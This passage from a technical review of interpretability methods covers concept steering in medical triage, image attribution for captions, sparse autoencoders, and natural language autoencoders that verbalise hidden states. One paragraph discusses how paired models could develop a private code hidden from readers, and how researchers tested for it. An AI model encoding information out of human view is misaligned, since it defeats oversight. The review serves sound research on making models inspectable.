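| Hazard concepts set to high values typical of caught hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The chosen concepts did no better than random ones (*p* = 0.84), and every version lost more correct detections than would be acceptable in a safety tool. Basu and colleagues conclude that steering disrupted the model's text generally instead of correcting its errors.

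That reading is probably right, but the model may have had little judgement to correct. It flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so its flags were barely related to danger. If it had redrawn its answers at random, still flagging 36% of the physician's hazards, it would have "corrected" about 30 of the 85 and lost about 30 of the 47, which is close to what happened with random concepts.

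The set-up made good performance unlikely. Guide Labs released Steerling-8B as a base model, without training to follow instructions, and a program searched its free text for keywords that signal urgency. When Basu and colleagues refined this search for Qwen 2.5, an ordinary model in the same study, that model's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. They argue that the crude search affects steered and unsteered text equally, but it still adds noise to both. The choice of concepts was also based on very few examples, with 47 caught hazards spread over as many as 18 categories.

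The paper mistakenly describes all 33,732 concepts in the library as medical. The library is general, and about 2,700 of its concepts (8%) are medical. Even these are topics, such as drug interactions, that fit a harmless question as well as a dangerous one.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparse concept scores. Because 99.92% of the scores were below 0.01, they infer that the concepts contribute almost nothing. Sparsity alone doesn't support this, because a few active concepts can account for a large part of a prediction. The remaining 0.08% of the 33,732 concepts is about 27, close to the 32 that the design allows at each position. Their finding that the scores of hazard-related concepts differed by only 0.002 on average between caught and missed hazards is more telling, because it means there was hardly any difference for steering to restore.

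Other methods struggled on the same task. Steering Qwen through a sparse autoencoder changed none of its answers. Adding a direction calculated from Qwen's successes and failures worked best, correcting 19 of 79 missed hazards but losing 4 of 65 correct detections. The study is fair evidence that a named concept layer does not guarantee that people can correct a model's mistakes, but it is weak evidence about what the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B could do with concepts chosen for their meaning.

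### How the concept scores arise

Even a perfect breakdown of a word's score covers only the model's last step. It can show that "tenancy law", with a score of 0.9, added 1.8 to the score for "lease", but not how the model computed the 0.9, which comes from 32 layers of ordinary computation followed by a small network that reads the result. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, describing their guarantee as one about particular questions and not about every neuron.

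Ismail and colleagues use a method called integrated gradients to trace a concept score back to the words of the prompt. It starts from the special token that stands for a hidden word, moves in small steps towards the real word, and adds up how much each step changes the concept score. Knowing that "landlord" accounts for most of the tenancy score would be useful, but the result is an estimate made after the fact, like those for models with no concept layer. The hidden-word token is a sensible starting point because training gives it a meaning, but the blends between it and the real word are not inputs the model was trained on. The method also leaves out the steps between the words and the score, so it can't show, for instance, whether the model computed who owed money to whom.

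This matters most for specific claims. Suppose the model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and the leading named concept is Australian geography. That concept probably makes "Sydney" more likely too. The choice between the two cities comes from the unnamed concepts, the residual, or fine differences among the named vectors, all of which depend on the earlier layers that retrieved the fact. Similarly, in a description of a wren, a concept for bird anatomy can explain why the text mentions a tail, but not why it says that the tail is raised.

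Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, expose more of the intermediate steps. Their ParityTransformer has a sparse bottleneck in every layer, so each layer's main processing step can use only the few features that pass through the bottleneck. They estimate that, at 1.3 billion parameters, the model takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as an ordinary model of the same ability. The features also have no names, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one means.

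## Explaining descriptions from models without a concept layer

Few models that write descriptions have a concept layer like Steerling-8B's, so researchers have to explain the models' text after training. Suppose a vision-language model without a concept layer captions a photograph "A small brown wren on a branch with its tail raised." A birdwatcher might ask which part of the photograph led to the word "raised", and what inside the model represented the raised tail.

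These questions are harder to answer for a caption than for a species label. A classifier makes a single choice, based only on the photograph. A captioner makes a new choice for every word, among tens of thousands of tokens, and the probability it gives to word *yₜ* is

*p*(*yₜ* | *x*, prompt, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁).

Each word the model generates depends on the image *x*, the prompt and all the words before it (*DEX-AR*, 2026), and can have a different explanation.

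The image can also influence a word either directly or through earlier words, and the method in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) distinguishes between the two. For example, the photograph may have led the model to write "wren", and the phrase "wren on a branch with its tail" may then have led it to write "raised" because of learned word patterns, regardless of the tail's position in the photograph.

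### Linking words to parts of the image

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, introduce EAGLE, a method that finds the parts of an image that a chosen word depends on. It divides the image into 64 regions and gives any set of regions *S* the score

*F*(*S*) = *p*(word | only *S* visible) + 1 − *p*(word | *S* hidden).

The first term is high if the regions are enough to produce the word, and the rest is high if the word is unlikely without them. If the model gives "raised" a probability of 0.8 from the tail alone and 0.3 from the photograph without the tail, the tail scores 0.8 + (1 − 0.3) = 1.5. EAGLE starts with the best single region and keeps adding whichever region gives the set the highest score, until it has ranked all 64. This requires scoring 2,080 sets of regions (64 + 63 + … + 1).

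To test a ranking, Chen and colleagues computed an insertion score by revealing the regions from most to least important and averaging the word's probability along the way. For the deletion score, they hid the regions in the same order. They also checked how often the most important point lay inside the outline of the object the word names. The table gives results for object words in captions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote for COCO photographs.

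| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Inside the outline | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.42 | 0.48 | 14% | 25 s |
| IGOS++ | 0.48 | 0.35 | 60% | 53 s |
| TAM | 0.58 | 0.32 | 41% | 5 s |
| EAGLE | 0.81 | 0.21 | 74% | 436 s |

EAGLE leads on the first two measures partly because its search maximises nearly the same quantities. Still, both measures come from actually changing the image, and hiding the top-ranked regions makes the word much less likely. The outline check is more independent of the search, but it tests whether a map matches human expectations. If a model recognised surfboards by the waves around them, a map that accurately showed this would fail the check.

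Hiding regions also produces pictures unlike any photograph. A cleaner test of the word "raised" would replace the raised tail with a lowered one and check whether the caption changes to match. Chen and colleagues only hide and reveal regions.

EAGLE also estimates how much a word depends on the words before it rather than on the image. It reveals the image regions one by one and, at each step, adds the amount by which the word's probability exceeds its lowest value. Suppose that as four regions appear, the probability of "wren" is 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, and the probability of "tail" is 0.85, 0.87, 0.88 and 0.88. "Wren" scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.1 and "tail" scores only 0.08, so "tail" comes almost entirely from the words before it.

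This calculation keeps the earlier words fixed, so it misses any influence the image had through them. "Tail" can score close to zero even if the model would never have written it without first recognising a wren. *Tracing the Evidence* estimates how much each image patch and each word contributes to every later word, so it can also trace the image's influence through earlier words.

Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE to investigate models' wrong answers about whether an object was in a picture. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in one picture, and EAGLE traced the mistake to a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon that a fork partly covered, but recognised it once the team hid the head of the fork. With at most 10% of the regions hidden, EAGLE corrected about twice as many errors as the best alternative. But the search requires the right answer in advance, so it can help diagnose known mistakes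 but not find new ones.

*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) starts from an approach that needs less computation: applying the model's output layer to the internal numbers for each image patch and reading off the score for the word. The resulting map shows where the model holds information that matches the word, but not whether the model used it. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It studies the attention heads, components that pass information from one position to another, that help a model read text in images. When the researchers forced these heads to take information from a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". The heads can evidently turn part of an image into a fitting word, but the experiment doesn't show how often they do so in ordinary captions.

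### Breaking hidden states into concepts

A map that highlights the wren's tail doesn't show whether the model responded to the tail's posture, colour or shape. Other methods therefore look for concepts in the model's hidden states.

In *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024) build a small dictionary of concepts for one word at a time, such as "dog".

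1. It collects the images for which both the model's caption and a human caption contain "dog".
2. For each image, it takes the hidden state from which the model produces "dog", in the last layer before the output.
3. It puts these hidden states into a matrix *Z* and looks for 20 concept vectors *U*, with activity levels *V* of zero or more, that minimise ‖*Z* − *UV*‖² + λ‖*V*‖₁. As in a sparse autoencoder, the second term keeps most concepts inactive.
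4. It labels each concept with the words that the output layer ranks highest for its vector, and with the five images in which it is most active.

The concepts for "dog" included black fur, brown fur, long hair, puppies, running, and dogs together with cats. One concept separated hot dogs from the animal. The hidden state for a single word evidently contains much more information than the word itself.

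Parekh and colleagues used CLIP to measure how well the words for an image's most active concept matched the image. They compared the results with those for random words, human captions, and a simple baseline that uses some of the original hidden states as its dictionary.

| Word | Random words | Simple baseline | Learned concepts | Human captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.610 | 0.783 |
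| Cat | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.798 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.727 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.736 |

The learned concepts scored between a third and two thirds of the way from random words to human captions. The simple baseline did about as well for trains and better for buses, but its concepts were repetitive. On average, a pair of its concepts shared 37% to 62% of their words, compared with 9% to 18% for the learned concepts.

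These scores show that the words suit the image, but not that the concepts influenced the caption. Parekh and colleagues say they want to understand the model's representations, not explain its output. Their choice of layer also limits what the concepts could explain, because a hidden state in the last layer affects only the word the model is about to write. A "brown" concept found there can't be the reason "brown" appears elsewhere in the caption. Concepts from earlier layers could affect other words, but those from the first layers fitted their images no better than random words, and the fit began to improve at around layer 20 of 32.

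#### Adding a user's concepts to a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder, like the one in DN-CBM, learns one large set of features for all images instead of a small set for each word. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained one with 65,536 features on the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA and gave each feature two scores.

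The interpretability score measures how closely a feature's activity across many images follows CLIP's scores for the best-fitting phrase, which becomes the feature's name. For the steerability score, the team turned the feature up strongly, asked LLaVA for one word about a blank white image, and compared the answer with the feature's name.

| | High steerability | Low steerability |
|---|---|---|
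| High interpretability | 18.8% | 19.9% |
| Low interpretability | 25.0% | 36.3% |

"High" means above the average for all features, so the table can't show how many features are good enough for practical use. Interpretability and steerability were almost unrelated. Of the features with high interpretability, 49% were also highly steerable, compared with 41% of the rest, so a fitting name is little evidence that a feature controls the matching word.

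The autoencoder also had no feature for many concepts that a user might want, including 27% of one list of concepts related to ImageNet and 45% of another, although it had learned from ImageNet photographs. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, point out that when a concept is missing, the autoencoder may have missed it or the underlying model may not represent it. Autoencoders that start from different random values also learn different features. Some gaps may also come from the naming method, which gives each feature only its best-fitting phrase, so a concept counts as missing if another phrase always fits slightly better.

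The team's solution, the Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoder (CB-SAE), keeps only the 30,000 features with the best combined scores and adds a concept layer for phrases on the user's list that those features don't cover. As in the label-free CBM, CLIP supplies the concept scores for training. Another loss penalizes differences between the original concepts and those the concept layer predicts from the rebuilt vector, which makes the added concepts easier to steer.

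Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across two versions of LLaVA and an image generator. The steerability figure looks slightly too high because it includes a 14% gain for one version of LLaVA whose two steerability scores rose by only about 7% each. Correcting this lowers the average to about 12%.

Most of the improvement also came from deleting weak features, as the results for LLaVA-1.5 show.

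| Features | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Features kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Concepts added from the list | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

The list adds named units for concepts that were missing. These units were the most interpretable, but partly because they learned from CLIP's scores and the test compares them with scores from another CLIP model. They also didn't always steer LLaVA correctly. For example, it output "computer" when the team turned up the unit for "canine".

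As with Steerling-8B, steering shows that a feature can produce a word, but it doesn't show that the feature produced the word in ordinary use. A researcher could test this by switching off a "raised tail" feature while the model captions the wren photograph, then checking whether "raised" disappears and the rest of the caption stays the same.

In a related test from their medical triage study, Basu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to steer Qwen 2.5 on the top 20 of 3,695 features associated with hazards, and none of the model's answers changed. The autoencoder may be the reason, since it was trained on only 400 cases and had about 1,455 features active per token, which is far from sparse. Even so, the result shows that a feature's statistical association with a topic is weak evidence that the feature affects the model's answers.

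### Describing hidden states in free text

Researchers have also trained language models to describe hidden states in ordinary sentences, so that descriptions aren't limited to a fixed dictionary. One kind, the activation oracle, receives another model's hidden states and a question about them, then writes an answer. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) extends the idea to image generators.

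Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits the training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) gets its training answers from other explanation methods, so it depends on how good those methods are. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without any known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which they developed at the AI company Anthropic, consists of two language models. The first turns a hidden state *h* into a short text *z*, and the second tries to rebuild the hidden state from the text alone. Training minimises the average of

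‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²,

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the rebuilt hidden state. For three Claude models, the rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. To prevent this, the team first trained them on ordinary summaries and then penalised the first model for drifting from that style. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the texts, reordering their points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt states only slightly worse, so the second model seems to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meaning.

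#### Editing the explanation

The team also tested whether the texts describe something that affects the output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the references to a rabbit with references to a mouse, rebuilt a hidden state from each version of the text, and added the difference between the two states to the model's own hidden state. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

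The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may have made "mouse" more likely in any context. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model nearly always gave an even number when a user asked for a random odd one. The researchers edited the NLA's text to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

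In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that this hidden state affects the choice of number, but argue that the added vector may work like a new instruction. They also argue that the experiment can't show whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or something else. The equivalent test for a caption would change "tail raised" to "tail lowered" in the explanation and check whether the caption changes to match. Even if it did, the test wouldn't show what the original state represented.

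#### Fluent and wrong

NLA texts contain many false statements about the input, and their frequency stayed roughly constant during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that did not appear in the passage. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true.

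Šekrst and Geld trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a text for identifying the hidden state well enough that the second model can rebuild it, even if the description is false. Results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this. Deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting false statements on a related topic worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. Naming the wrong Korean source still helps locate the right region of the model's internal space.

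*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a comparable method. Chalnev's texts identified the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same hidden states better than the texts did.

A description can also be true without revealing anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two older methods on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. LIT is trained to answer questions about hidden states, and Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a language model without further training. As a control, the team gave the same language model the original text instead of hidden states.

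| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Input text only | 64% | 68% |

Neither method did better overall than the control, so correct answers on this test aren't evidence that a method has read the knowledge of the model being described. When the describing model knew facts that the other model didn't, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

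Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe a model's hidden states in text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, a book's historical period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than from the documents. This suggests that the hidden states hold information that the model doesn't report when asked. But the model that writes the descriptions may have inferred some of these answers itself, a risk that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

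Another of their tests is closer to the question about the wren. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a marker pointed to a wrong option. When it answered wrongly, the researchers removed the marker and asked the question again to see whether the marker had caused the mistake. They then checked whether the NLA's text revealed the cause. The NLA improved at this early in training, but neither longer training nor a better design helped further. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that hidden states contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, an NLA's text could show that a captioner represents a raised tail, but not whether the caption would change if the tail were down.

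Free-text descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of attributes, but they are harder to check. A developer can compare a model's "black wing" scores with labels for thousands of photographs and learn how often the scores are wrong. A sentence written for one hidden state has no such error rate, and its fluency doesn't show whether it is true. A missing detail is also hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that a concept can be present in the hidden states without appearing in the oracle's answer.

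Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false statements by having another language model reward true ones and penalise false ones for a short period at the end of training. When they did this throughout training, the texts became vague. The judging model could only check statements about the input. Given the photograph, such a judge could confirm that the wren's tail is raised, but finding out whether the raised tail caused the model to write "raised" would still require intervening on the image or the hidden state.
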